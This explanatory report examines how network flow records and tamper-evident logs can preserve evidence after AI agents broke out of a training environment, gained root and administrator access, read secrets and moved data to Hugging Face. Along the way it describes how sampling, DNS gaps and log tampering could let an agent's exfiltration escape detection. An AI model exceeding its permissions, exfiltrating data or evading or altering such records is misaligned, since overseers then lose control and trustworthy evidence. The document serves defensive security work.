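For the 16 MB archive that an agent uploaded to a public dataset on Hugging Face, a flow record would show a transfer to an address belonging to Hugging Face or its hosting provider. A connection log might add Hugging Face's name. Neither would distinguish the upload from the legitimate traffic that AI developers exchange with Hugging Face all day. An investigator would need a proxy that decrypted the request, or Hugging Face's own logs, to learn which dataset received the archive.

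### How much does sampling miss?

Examining every packet on a busy network takes a lot of processing, so many recorders examine only a sample. Sampling works well for managing a network, where the aim is to see which services use the most capacity, but it is unreliable for deciding whether a particular file left.

Suppose a recorder examines one packet in N, chosen at random. The probability that it skips any given packet is 1 − 1/N. To miss a flow of n packets altogether, it must skip all n of them, which has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^n. The probability that the flow appears in the records is therefore:

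P(seen) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n

For a recorder that samples one packet in 1,000, and packets that each carry 1,448 bytes of data, this gives:

| Packets in the flow | Data carried | Probability that the flow appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 kB | 1% |
| 100 | 145 kB | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MB | 63% |
| 3,000 | 4.3 MB | 95% |

A stolen password or access token fits into ten packets, so this recorder would miss the theft about 99 times in 100. It might even miss part of the 16 MB archive. If the agent had sent the archive's five parts over separate connections, and the parts were equal in size, the recorder would have had an 11% chance of missing each part and a 44% chance of missing at least one.

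When a sampled flow appears in the log, its recorded size is an estimate. Google engineers Sachs and Raz (2025) explain in *VPC Flow Logs* how Google Cloud calculates it. If the recorder samples 5% of packets and captures five from a flow, the log records 100. With 95% confidence, the packet count is accurate to within about 196/√c per cent, where c is the number of packets sampled. The same formula applies to bytes if the packets are similar in size, but the error is larger if their sizes vary widely.

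The 731 MB file would fill about 505,000 packets. A recorder that samples one packet in 1,000 would capture about 505 of them, so its estimate of the file's size would have a margin of error of nearly 9%, or 64 MB either way. That estimate would show that a very large transfer had taken place, but an extra 50 MB file sent over the same connection could fall within the margin of error.

Google's sampling rate varies with how busy the physical machine is. Sachs and Raz give one in 1,000 as an example for a machine handling massive traffic, while a quiet one may sample everything. For 10,000 packets, or about 14 MB, they put the accuracy at 93% on a typical machine and 46% on one at the 99.9th percentile, where sampling is sparsest. Customers cannot change this rate, but they can control a second stage, which discards a share of the finished log entries. Google Cloud keeps half of the entries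 by default when a customer sets up logging through one of its two interfaces. A theft short enough to fit into one entry would then have at most an even chance of appearing, however much data it moved.

Sachs and Raz suggest improving accuracy by adding up traffic over longer periods or across many connections. This is sound advice for dividing up a bill, but an investigator usually needs to examine one connection by one machine at one moment.

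Records meant as evidence should therefore be unsampled at the boundary of the environment, where traffic leaves it. The boundary usually carries much less traffic than the network inside, so unsampled recording is more feasible there, and sampling may be acceptable inside. Google Cloud's standard flow logs don't provide unsampled records on busy machines, so customers would have to make their own from copied traffic or at a gateway they control. Even an unsampled recorder can drop packets when overloaded, and IPFIX has counters for reporting how many packets the recorder ignored.

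### What a flow record never holds

A basic record has only the key, counts and times, though IPFIX lets manufacturers add fields such as a guess at which application produced the traffic. Because a basic record has none of the content, two transfers of 731 MB might be two copies of one file or two different files of the same size. Encrypting or compressing a file before sending it can also change its size, which makes it harder to match to anything on the victim's list.

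A flow record also does not identify the person or agent behind an address. Several agents may share a machine, and many machines may share a public address. For some of its services, AWS can add to its logs the identifier of the container, an isolated compartment in which a program runs. If an operator ran each agent in its own container and recorded which container each agent used, that identifier could link a transfer to an agent. However, AWS warns that such fields are best-effort approximations that may be missing or wrong.

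A flow record also does not show the purpose of a transfer. When an agent downloads a stolen file, the record can have the same port, the same protocol and about the same size as when it downloads a software package for its task. If the agent has permission to use the destination platform, the address looks normal too.

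## Where must records be made and kept so that an agent cannot reach them?

Records are safest when a device outside the agent's environment makes them and sends them straight to a store where nobody, including the organisation's own administrators, can delete them. By 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had enough access to stop a recorder running on a machine they had taken over or make its records inaccurate, and possibly to switch off the cloud provider's recording. A recorder working from a passive copy of the network traffic would probably have kept working, but public cloud customers can rarely install one, so they have to combine weaker protections that are unlikely to fail together.

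### What had the agents gained?

OpenAI reports that on 19 July:

- Agents obtained root on a worker node, one of the machines that run programs for a cluster.
- They gained administrator rights over a cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI managed as one.
- They obtained credentials for the cloud services that held OpenAI's secrets and controlled access to its systems.
- They created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines.

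Agents kept gaining access for hours after the alert at 12:03 UTC. They read the secrets at 14:43, obtained root on the node at 15:59 and created a new administrator account on the package service at 16:48. At 17:11 someone deleted objects that agents had created in the cluster, but it is unclear from OpenAI's chronology whether this was the agents or the staff. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Recording therefore has to withstand several more hours of intrusion after somebody notices a problem.

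### Where should the recorder be?

The table applies the agents' access on 19 July to six possible recorders.

| Recorder | Could the agents have stopped or falsified it? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the agent's container | Yes | Very low | It runs where the agent has most control |
| Sensor on the host machine | Yes, on the node where they had root | Low; it uses some of the machine's capacity | It shares a machine with the agent |
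| Hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical one | Probably not | Moderate; in a public cloud, only the provider can add a recorder here | An agent may escape from its virtual machine |
| Gateway that outgoing traffic must pass through | Yes, in the case of the package service, which acted as one | Moderate; a fault can cut off everyone's access | It has to accept traffic from the agent, which can attack it directly |
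| Cloud provider's flow logs | They might have stopped them, but probably not falsified them | Low; the provider charges by volume | An administrator of the customer's account can switch them off |
| Passive network tap | No | High; it needs hardware and access to the cable | It misses traffic that takes another route |

Sensors on the host are worth having even though an agent with root can stop them. They can link a connection to the program that made it, which a network recorder can't do. Whatever a sensor sent to a safe store before the agent gained root remains good evidence, and a sensor that stops reporting gives responders a reason to investigate. But host sensors can miss activity even while they are running. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, monitored agents from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.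 When a monitored process started other processes, including ones in containers, the monitor could miss their activity. They had to extend the monitor before it covered every setup they tested.

A recorder in the hypervisor would probably have survived in July, because root access inside a virtual machine gives no control over the software beneath it. But in October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents the company had set to attack its own defences had found escapes from hardened virtual machines. An agent that escaped into the hypervisor could interfere with any recording there.

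Root access on a worker node would not have let the agents alter the cloud provider's flow logs. But anyone with the right permissions in the control plane, the system through which customers create machines and change settings, can turn logging off. The agents had permission to create load balancers, but OpenAI does not say whether they could also have changed the logging settings. An organisation can reduce this risk by removing permission to change logging settings from the account where agents run and by alerting a separate team whenever those settings change.

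Someone outside could have fetched data through the load balancers, and a tap on the usual exit would have missed the transfer. A flow log that covers a whole virtual network is better than one that covers a fixed list of machines, because it also covers equipment added later.

A passive tap has no address on the network it copies and accepts no logins from it, so nothing the agents gained would have given them control of it. However, the machine attached to the tap reads traffic that an agent may have written, and a flaw in its software can expose it to attack. In 2004 the Witty worm spread through a flaw in how a family of security products read network traffic, then overwrote parts of the infected machines' disks. A recorder that reads only packet headers needs much less software than one that interprets web pages and files, so it is sensible to make flow records on one machine and run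 any deeper analysis on another.

An administrator can turn off any recorder in the table, perhaps to fix a fault, and forget to turn it on again. An agent could also steal an administrator's login and turn the recorder off. Requiring a second person's approval to turn off recording helps in both cases but slows repairs. An alarm in a separate system also helps, by sounding when records stop arriving.

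### Why shouldn't the filter be the only recorder?

A gateway that filters traffic can also keep useful logs. OpenAI's web cache gave agents controlled access to internet content. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI could later date those steps to the minute and identify a Google search that agents sent through the relay. A basic flow record would have shown only traffic to and from the cache.

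A filter logs its own decisions, so a mistake in the filter can also make its log misleading. In October, Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation, that could let data leave through an approved server without the sandbox contacting the final recipient. A log of the filter's decisions would show only a permitted connection. A second recorder at the same point would provide an independent count of the bytes sent to the approved server, though it would not identify the final recipient either. An investigator could then check whether the agent's task explained that amount and search the server's own records for where the data went next.

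An agent that takes over a filter may also gain control of the filter's log. For example, once agents had become administrators of OpenAI's package service, the service's records of what it had fetched for them became less trustworthy.

The filter and the recorder should therefore run on separate machines, with different software and different administrators. Staff can then compare the recorder's counts with the filter's log. If the log is missing traffic that the recorder counted, the traffic may have bypassed the filter or someone may have changed the log.

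### Where should the store be?

Protecting the recorder achieves little if an agent can delete the finished records. This table applies the same access to five kinds of store.

| Store | Would the records have survived? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cloud account as the agents' environment | Doubtful | Lowest | One stolen login may open both |
| Separate account with separate credentials | Yes, if nothing in the first account gave access to the second | Low; it needs its own administrators | Shared tools and passwords can connect the accounts |
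| Write-once storage with a retention lock | Yes, once the records had arrived | Low to moderate; the owner must pay until the lock expires | It keeps false records as well as true ones |
| Store behind a one-way link | Yes, once the records had arrived | High; it needs special hardware | The recorder gets no confirmation of arrival |
| Third party | Yes, unless the agents had credentials that allowed deletion | Fees, and less confidentiality | The custodian may fail or suffer its own break-in |

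Putting logs in a separate account often isolates them less than it appears to. If that account's password had been among the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July, the separation would not have protected the logs. The agents also stole tokens for the platform that OpenAI used to test and deploy software for its research environment. If an organisation uses one such platform to configure both the log account and the account being logged, an agent that controls the platform may be able to reach both. The recorder's own credential should allow it to add records but not to read, change or delete them. An agent that took over the recorder could then add false records, but could not read, change or delete earlier ones.

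Write-once storage locks records against change or deletion until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service has a weaker mode, in which users with special permission can override the lock, and a stricter one, in which even the account's most powerful user cannot delete a record early without closing the whole account. Only the stricter mode is suitable where an agent might gain administrator access. Neither mode protects records that the recorder has not yet sent to storage. If the recorder sends a batch every ten minutes, an agent that takes control of it could destroy up to ten minutes of evidence, so sending records more often reduces the possible loss.

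A one-way link, or data diode, is usually an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An agent that controls the sending side gets no replies from the record store, so it cannot log in or inspect its contents, though it can still send false or malformed records. Because the store cannot request a lost record again, operators usually number the records and send extra copies. Data diodes suit an organisation with its own data centre much better than a cloud customer.

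Storing records with a third party is the only one of these options that also protects them from the operator. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had reasons to want a favourable account of July's events, and an outside copy would make it harder for a company to remove an embarrassing record unnoticed. Some organisations already have such a copy without having planned it, because many security tools send their data to the manufacturer. The safety of that copy depends on whether a stolen credential, such as the sensor credentials that agents obtained in July, allows someone to delete data or only to submit it.

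An organisation that does not want to share its records can give the third party only cryptographic fingerprints of them, which would reveal a change but could not restore a deleted record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which several organisations use a shared ledger so that no single custodian has to be trusted, but notes that this does not solve the problem of matching records from different organisations.

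A cloud customer could reasonably start with flow logs for its whole network and a second recorder that receives mirrored traffic from the network's exit. Both would send records to strictly locked storage in a separate account. A third-party copy is worth the extra cost for dangerous tests, such as those where an operator has deliberately removed a model's safeguards.

### What has OpenAI changed?

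In its technical report, OpenAI describes new controls that should stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new routes out. These controls respond directly to weaknesses like the one that let agents create load balancers. High-risk workloads now have two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for intrusions, signs of data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. Monitoring volume could have helped with the 731 MB download but is unlikely to detect the theft of a password.

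OpenAI is also setting a common baseline for monitoring identity systems, networks and the control plane across its research environments, which should make the environments easier to compare. It is adding host sensors, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets the goal that no single compromise should open a path to the internet. A similar rule would be good for evidence, so that no single compromise gives an agent control of both a route out and the only record of it. OpenAI said in the same post that it was improving its collection of security logs, but it did not explain in either document where it keeps them, for how long, or who can delete them. Those details determine whether the logs would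 survive another intrusion.

The August changes did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering. Some cloud flow logs omit DNS queries, so an organisation can lack records of the same DNS traffic that its filter fails to block.

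OpenAI has since moved frontier training into offline environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes an approach that combines sandboxing with monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Working offline should make network records much easier to interpret, because any traffic to the outside is suspicious. The records are still necessary, because the agents that tested OpenAI's new defences found new paths to the internet, and an automatic stop works only if something detects the traffic first.

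### What does guidance ask of agent logs?

Some widely used agent software still protects its logs poorly. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested four popular open-source systems and tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. Their simulated attacker could send messages to the agent but had no direct access to its machine. The attack failed against the fourth system, Nanobot, which they ran with its optional sandbox switched on. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the result doesn't show how reliably an attacker could change the logs.

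Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the software running the agent should be able to write to its log, and that the storage should be append-only or tamper-evident. Programs can add entries to append-only storage but not change old ones. Root can usually lift this restriction, so if an agent may gain root on the machine, a copy of the log must also be stored elsewhere.

Official guidance is less specific. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for public comment on how organisations can make logs of agents' actions and intentions "tamper-proof and verifiable", but set no requirement. Surapani and colleagues overstate the draft when they describe the centre as calling for logs that resist tampering by agents.

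The wording also implies that agents will log their own actions, but a record is more useful after a break-in if the agent had no part in making it. The data-flow tracking that Booth and colleagues list as an area of interest covers the prompts and data that go into an agent, not the data that leaves it. Their project would initially cover agents that a business runs itself and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it fits OpenAI's position in July better than Hugging Face's.

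The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, comes closer to a recommendation. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and deploying organisations to protect those logs and make them tamper-evident. They also cite Google's observation that logs need independent protection because they can contain sensitive information, which makes them targets.

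Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. But they offer little evidence of convergence on tamper-evident trails. The passages they quote from the OECD, China and the EU concern keeping records, and none mentions tampering. Regulators and standards bodies seem to agree much more on keeping logs than on protecting them.

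They also make whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. OpenAI had not meant its agents to work together, so no one would have had this job in July. Network records avoid this problem because they cover all traffic that passes the recorder, even if no one planned for the agents to cooperate.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and listed tamper-resistant audit records among seven requirements for agent systems. They found that existing methods for keeping such records work well within one organisation but poorly across several. This is consistent with what OpenAI and Hugging Face experienced in July.

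### How long should organisations keep the records?

Records have to last from an agent's first relevant action until somebody realises they matter. OpenAI's agents first wrote to the package service on 20 April, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face 91 days later, on 20 July. Under a 90-day retention policy, a record of that first write, at 07:59 UTC, would have expired at 07:59 on 19 July, about four hours before the alert.

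This calculation depends on where the recorder is. The April write went to an internal server, so only a recorder between the sandbox and that server could have captured it. A recorder at the network's outer edge would have captured no sign of agents using the package service to reach outside hosts until 26 May, 55 days before the connection emerged.

Responders can also suspend deletion as soon as they suspect a problem. On 5 July, 76 days after the first write, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised the package service, and it preserved the service's storage. Suspending the deletion of network records that day would have saved April's records even under a 90-day retention policy. However, responders may not recognise an early warning. On 27 June, responders had traced a sweep of the research network to ExploitGym agents and advised that the test did not need to stop.

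The Wikimedia Foundation may have needed even older records for its search, since its findings appeared at least 142 days after the first edits it attributed to OpenAI's agents. Keeping records for 180 days would cover both cases with some margin, though a future intrusion could easily go unnoticed for longer.

Storage is a minor expense. If a recorder produces 2,000 records a second and each takes 100 bytes, the total is:

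2,000 × 100 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 17.3 GB a day

17.3 GB × 180 days = 3.1 TB

That fits on one ordinary hard drive, although evidence needs more than one copy. If each record represented 50 kB of traffic on average, storing the packets themselves would take 8.6 TB a day, 500 times as much. Monitoring the models also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its automated monitoring needs roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors.

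The store needs spare room because an incident can add many records. If an agent tried all 65,535 ports on each of 1,000 machines, the recorder would produce at least 65 million records, or 6.6 GB, more than a third of a normal day's total. A store that makes room by deleting its oldest records could lose the ones an investigator needs. The store should raise an alarm well before it is full.

Privacy is a better reason to limit retention. Flow records contain no messages, but six months of them could reveal that an employee contacted a clinic, a trade union or a journalist. They also show which of an organisation's systems communicate with each other, which would help an intruder. Surapani and colleagues warn that complete agent logs are also an attractive target because they can contain personal data and an agent's full instructions.

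They suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access to particular purposes, managing retention and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals. The first three suit flow records well, but noise would make the records poor evidence, because an investigator may need to know whether 16 MB or 20 MB left a particular machine.

An operator can avoid much of the conflict by putting its agents on a separate network from its staff and keeping long-term records only for the agents' network, where most of the traffic comes from machines. This is harder for Hugging Face because the public uses its platform all day. It could keep records of its internal production systems for 180 days and delete records of ordinary website visits sooner. But the agents also moved data through its public datasets, so deleting records of public traffic sooner would risk losing evidence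 of such transfers.

Nobody can delete a record under a retention lock early, even if it should never have been made. Organisations should therefore set the retention period before they turn the lock on, taking account of any legal minimum or maximum. While the records are retained, organisations can protect them by encrypting them and requiring two people to decrypt them together. The decryption key needs the same protection as the records, because an agent that destroyed every copy of the key would make the records unreadable without deleting them.

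## How can a reader tell whether records were changed, removed or misdated?

A reader can detect most changes and deletions by checking the records against a short value that the person who altered them could not reach. One such value can cover millions of records and takes almost no storage space. However, this check cannot show that a record was never made, or that an existing record was accurate when it was made. To check for either, the reader needs a second record from an independent source.

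| Problem | Example | How a reader can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a record | 731 MB becomes 7 MB | A hash chain or Merkle tree, if an outsider holds its latest hash; authentication codes, if the recorder has erased the keys that made them |
| Someone deleted a record | The entry for one upload disappears | The same methods, plus sequence numbers and heartbeats |
| The record was false from the start | A machine under an agent's control reports a result that never happened | Comparison with an independent record |
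| The time is wrong | The recorder's clock is two minutes slow | Measured clock offsets; trusted timestamps, which show the latest time at which somebody could have written the record |

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Even a slight change to the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Storing a hash beside each record would give little protection, because an intruder who changed the record could replace its hash too.

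A hash chain makes each hash depend on all the records so far:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash.

The example below replaces H with a toy function that a reader can check by hand. The function multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the transfer's size in megabytes, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0. Someone later changes the second record from 731 MB to 7 MB.

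| Record | Original size (MB) | Original hash | Size after the change (MB) | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 731 | 175 | 7 | 451 |
| 3 | 16 | 491 | 16 | 703 |

The third record is unchanged, but its hash is different because it depends on the second record's hash. A reader who knows that the chain originally ended in 491 can recalculate the hashes, get 703 and conclude that something has changed. If the original hashes are still in the log, the first mismatch also shows where the change is.

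The chain gives much less protection if the reader has only the log. Someone who changes the second record can recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent chain that ends in 703. Deleting the third record requires no recalculation, because the shorter chain is still valid and ends in 175.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. They edited and deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. Checking the chain revealed the tampering at nine places but missed it at the last entry, because no later hash depends on that entry. They apparently did not recalculate the later hashes after each edit, which a capable intruder would do. Their 90% detection rate therefore overstates the protection that a chain gives when all its hashes are on a compromised machine.

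### Forward-secure keys

A secret key can stop an intruder from recalculating the chain. The recorder uses the key to calculate a message authentication code for each entry, which nobody can produce without the key. But the recorder has to hold the key to use it, so an intruder who takes over the recorder also gets the key.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solve this by changing the key after every entry. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. Leaving out the encryption that keeps the entries private, the method works like this:

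1. The recorder shares a first key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere, and keeps no copy after using it.
2. For each entry, it extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one: A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
4. It permanently erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after the 1,000th entry finds only the key for the 1,001st. The intruder can calculate every later key from that one, but no earlier keys, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The trusted machine can calculate all the keys from A_0 and check every entry. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) precisely defines this kind of security, proves that practical constructions satisfy the definitions, and applies the results to logs that have to survive a break-in.

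The intruder can still delete earlier entries, and the trusted machine detects the deletion only when it next receives the log. Nothing protects entries written after the takeover. If the takeover happens after the recorder writes an entry but before it erases the key, the intruder can forge that entry too.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that a recorder with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their method, because it can send each entry there at once. Forward-secure keys are therefore most useful for flow records that the recorder hasn't sent yet. A log protected by these keys is poor evidence in a dispute between companies, because whoever holds A_0 can forge the whole log. If OpenAI held it, Hugging Face would still have to trust OpenAI.

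An intruder may gain root access moments after the action that let it in, so the recorder has to protect the entry for that action very quickly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system built to do this, which runs inside the Linux kernel and authenticates each entry before passing it to slower software for storage. Each processor core has its own key to avoid a bottleneck. On a 36-core machine, the secrets took up about 1.2 KB, compared with 3.2 MB in an earlier system, so an intruder has less to steal.

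Nitro keeps one running authentication code that covers all of a core's entries so far, and occasionally saves a copy with the log. The saved copies help a reader find where tampering began, but an intruder could cut off the recent entries and replace the current code with a saved one that matches the shortened log. Nitro encrypts the copies to prevent this.

### Merkle trees

To check one old record in a hash chain, a reader needs everything between that record and the latest hash. A Merkle tree lets the reader check it with much less data. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The log's owner hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The owner then joins the two results and hashes them to get a single value, the root. A change to any record changes the root.

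To prove that the third record is in the tree, the owner supplies the record, the hash of the fourth record and the combined hash of the first two. The reader hashes the third record, combines that hash with the hash of the fourth, and combines the result with the hash of the first two. If this gives the root that the owner published earlier, the third record was in the tree at that time and hasn't changed since. The reader doesn't need to see the other three records.

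The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Because 2^23 is about 8.4 million and 2^24 is about 16.8 million, a tree of 10 million records has 24 levels:

24 hashes × 32 bytes = 768 bytes

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a version for logs that keep growing. The prototype needed 3 KB to prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. The design can also prove that today's log contains everything an earlier root covered. Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, relies on the same two kinds of proof.

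Small proofs would be useful to two companies that don't want to show each other their full logs. OpenAI could give Hugging Face the flow records of traffic to Hugging Face's addresses and prove that each came from a log it had committed to in July. However, each proof includes the hash of a neighbouring record, and flow records are short and predictable, so someone could discover the neighbour's contents by hashing guesses until one matched. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

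A proof that each record is genuine doesn't show that OpenAI handed over all of them. Crosby and Wallach address this by labelling every branch of the tree with a summary of the attributes of the records below it. A reader who asks for all the records with a certain attribute, such as a destination address, can then check that the owner left none out. The labels also let the owner delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would suit an organisation that keeps some flow records longer than others.

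The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the digital signatures. A recorder producing 2,000 records a second, as in the earlier storage estimate, would have been slightly too fast for a single core in 2009. Current hardware should handle that rate easily, especially if the store signs one root for a whole batch of records.

### Why does an outsider need to hold a hash?

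Whoever controls the log can build a new tree or chain from altered records, so the reader needs an earlier root or hash from another source. The log's owner can publish it, or send it to an outside witness, who signs it and keeps a copy. In the toy example, a witness who received 491 would expose both the altered chain, which ends in 703, and the shortened one, which ends in 175.

The witness also prevents the owner from keeping two versions of the log and showing each to a different reader. Each version is internally consistent, so neither reader could detect this alone. Crosby and Wallach require either that readers compare the roots they have received or that the owner publish one root for everyone. They also assume that at least one auditor is honest and checks the log, because a published root gives no protection unless someone compares it with the log.

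One doubt about the July investigation is whether agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. An outside witness could have settled this. If the package service had linked its upload records in a hash chain and sent the witness the latest hash every hour, investigators could have checked for changes to anything posted up to the last hash sent before agents gained administrator rights.

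This protection never covers records written since the last hash was sent. If a store sends a hash every minute, an intruder can remove up to a minute of the newest records without contradicting the hashes the witness holds. Someone also has to notice when an expected hash doesn't arrive, because an owner who wanted to change recent records could delay sending it.

Schneier and Kelsey describe how two machines can record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. An intruder who takes over one machine then cannot change its earlier records without creating a mismatch with the hashes stored on the other. This takes few resources inside one organisation, but it would have given weaker protection at OpenAI in July, where agents had gained control of several connected systems. Exchanging hashes with another company would give better protection without revealing either company's records.

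Because hashes cannot restore a destroyed log, they are an addition to write-once storage, not a substitute for it.

### What does a blockchain add?

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single organisation can easily change past entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses one as an independent check on its records, which cover what the agent proposed to do, which rules or people approved it, what ran and what changed. The system chains the records, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 and writes a combined 32-byte hash to the blockchain, while the records stay with the operator.

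In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took about 48 microseconds to record each event. They describe all of this as added time, but ordinary logging took about 20 microseconds, so the protection added roughly 28. Each event took 512 bytes instead of 272. With the blockchain, the system caught every alteration they tried, including ten attempts to substitute a second version of the log, which the chain and tree had always missed. They used artificial workloads for these tamper tests, so the results show that the cryptography works as designed, but not whether a capable agent could get around the system.

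The price depends mostly on which blockchain the operator uses and how often it writes a hash. For 100,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The number of flow records hardly matters, because one hash can cover any number of them. At the same prices, writing one hash a minute would cost:

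1,440 hashes a day × $0.0023 = about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network

1,440 hashes a day × $6.885 = about $9,900 a day on Ethereum itself

The case for a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute may not have agreed beforehand on a witness they both trust. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in this position, since neither expected in early July to be investigating the other's systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain removes the need for such an agreement, but they did not test it against other witnesses and relied on reasoning alone. They accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that an ordinary witness may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already chosen one.

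The advantage seems smaller than they suggest. Hugging Face could rely on a witness it had not chosen in advance, as long as it believed that the witness had not helped OpenAI to cheat. OpenAI could make that easier to believe by using two or three unrelated witnesses. A blockchain also needs some arrangement in advance, because the operator has to announce which account it will use. Otherwise the operator could write hashes of two different logs from two accounts and later reveal the more flattering log. A blockchain is reasonable for an operator that cannot predict who will question its records, but for most organisations a few independent witnesses would do the same job.

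### How can a reader notice missing records?

A log can be incomplete even if its hash chain is unbroken, because an event that never entered the log has no hash. Numbering helps to find records that disappeared after the recorder made them. Each IPFIX message includes a count of the data records sent so far. If every message holds 30 records and the count goes from 5,000 to 5,030 to 5,090, one message is missing from the store. The older NetFlow version 9 counts messages instead, so a gap in its numbering doesn't show how many records are missing.

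A busy network can also lose messages, so a gap does not prove tampering. The counter restarts from zero after about 4.3 billion records, which takes 25 days at 2,000 records a second. A store that keeps records for 180 days should therefore add its own, longer sequence number.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes numbering the entries recorded from every channel through which agents act, such as calls to tools and messages to other agents. The system would raise an alarm as soon as an entry arrives with a number missing before it. The paper presents a design without measurements, but one of its simplest ideas would help any operator. Before the agents start, the operator signs and publishes a list of the channels it will record and those it knows it won't. Investigators can then tell evidence that has disappeared from evidence the operator never planned to collect.

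Numbering cannot reveal that a recorder has stopped completely, because no later record arrives to show the gap. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the recorder sends at fixed intervals even when there is no traffic. If one is due every ten seconds and none arrives for a minute, something is wrong with the recorder or its connection. Heartbeats matter especially in an offline environment like the ones where OpenAI now trains its frontier models, because the log there should be empty even when the recorder is working.

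Ordinary software faults can lose a large share of records. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested the audit log of a system that controls what agents may do. When one program at a time wrote to the log, it contained every step. When two wrote at once, 9.66% of the records were lost, and with eight, 31.32%. Some lines were also damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them without warning. When the programs took turns writing, no records were lost in five repetitions for each number of programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

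If several programs write to a hash chain at once, two of them could build on the same earlier hash, and the broken chain would look like tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by passing all entries through a single writer.

Security features can themselves cause losses. Zhao and colleagues ran seven demanding workloads, including a simulated mail server, and counted the log entries that each system dropped:

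| System | Protects against tampering? | Entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

Even when QuickLog2 had lost nearly all of its entries, a reader could still verify the ones that remained. These were extreme tests of records made on a host, so they don't predict how many flow records a network device would lose. But they show that an operator should test a protected log under heavy load before relying on it.

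None of these methods can detect an event that the recorder never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for cases where an operator's own log is the only evidence. Suppose two histories are identical except that in one, an agent also did something forbidden and the log omitted it. The log, its signatures and any hashes that an outsider holds are the same in both histories, so no method of checking them can distinguish the two.

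A reader can find missing records by comparing the log with one that somebody else keeps. In an invented example from the same work, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the organisation's mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's log proves that the agent's log doesn't cover everything sent from that account, but it doesn't prove who sent the fourth email, because a person may also have used the account.

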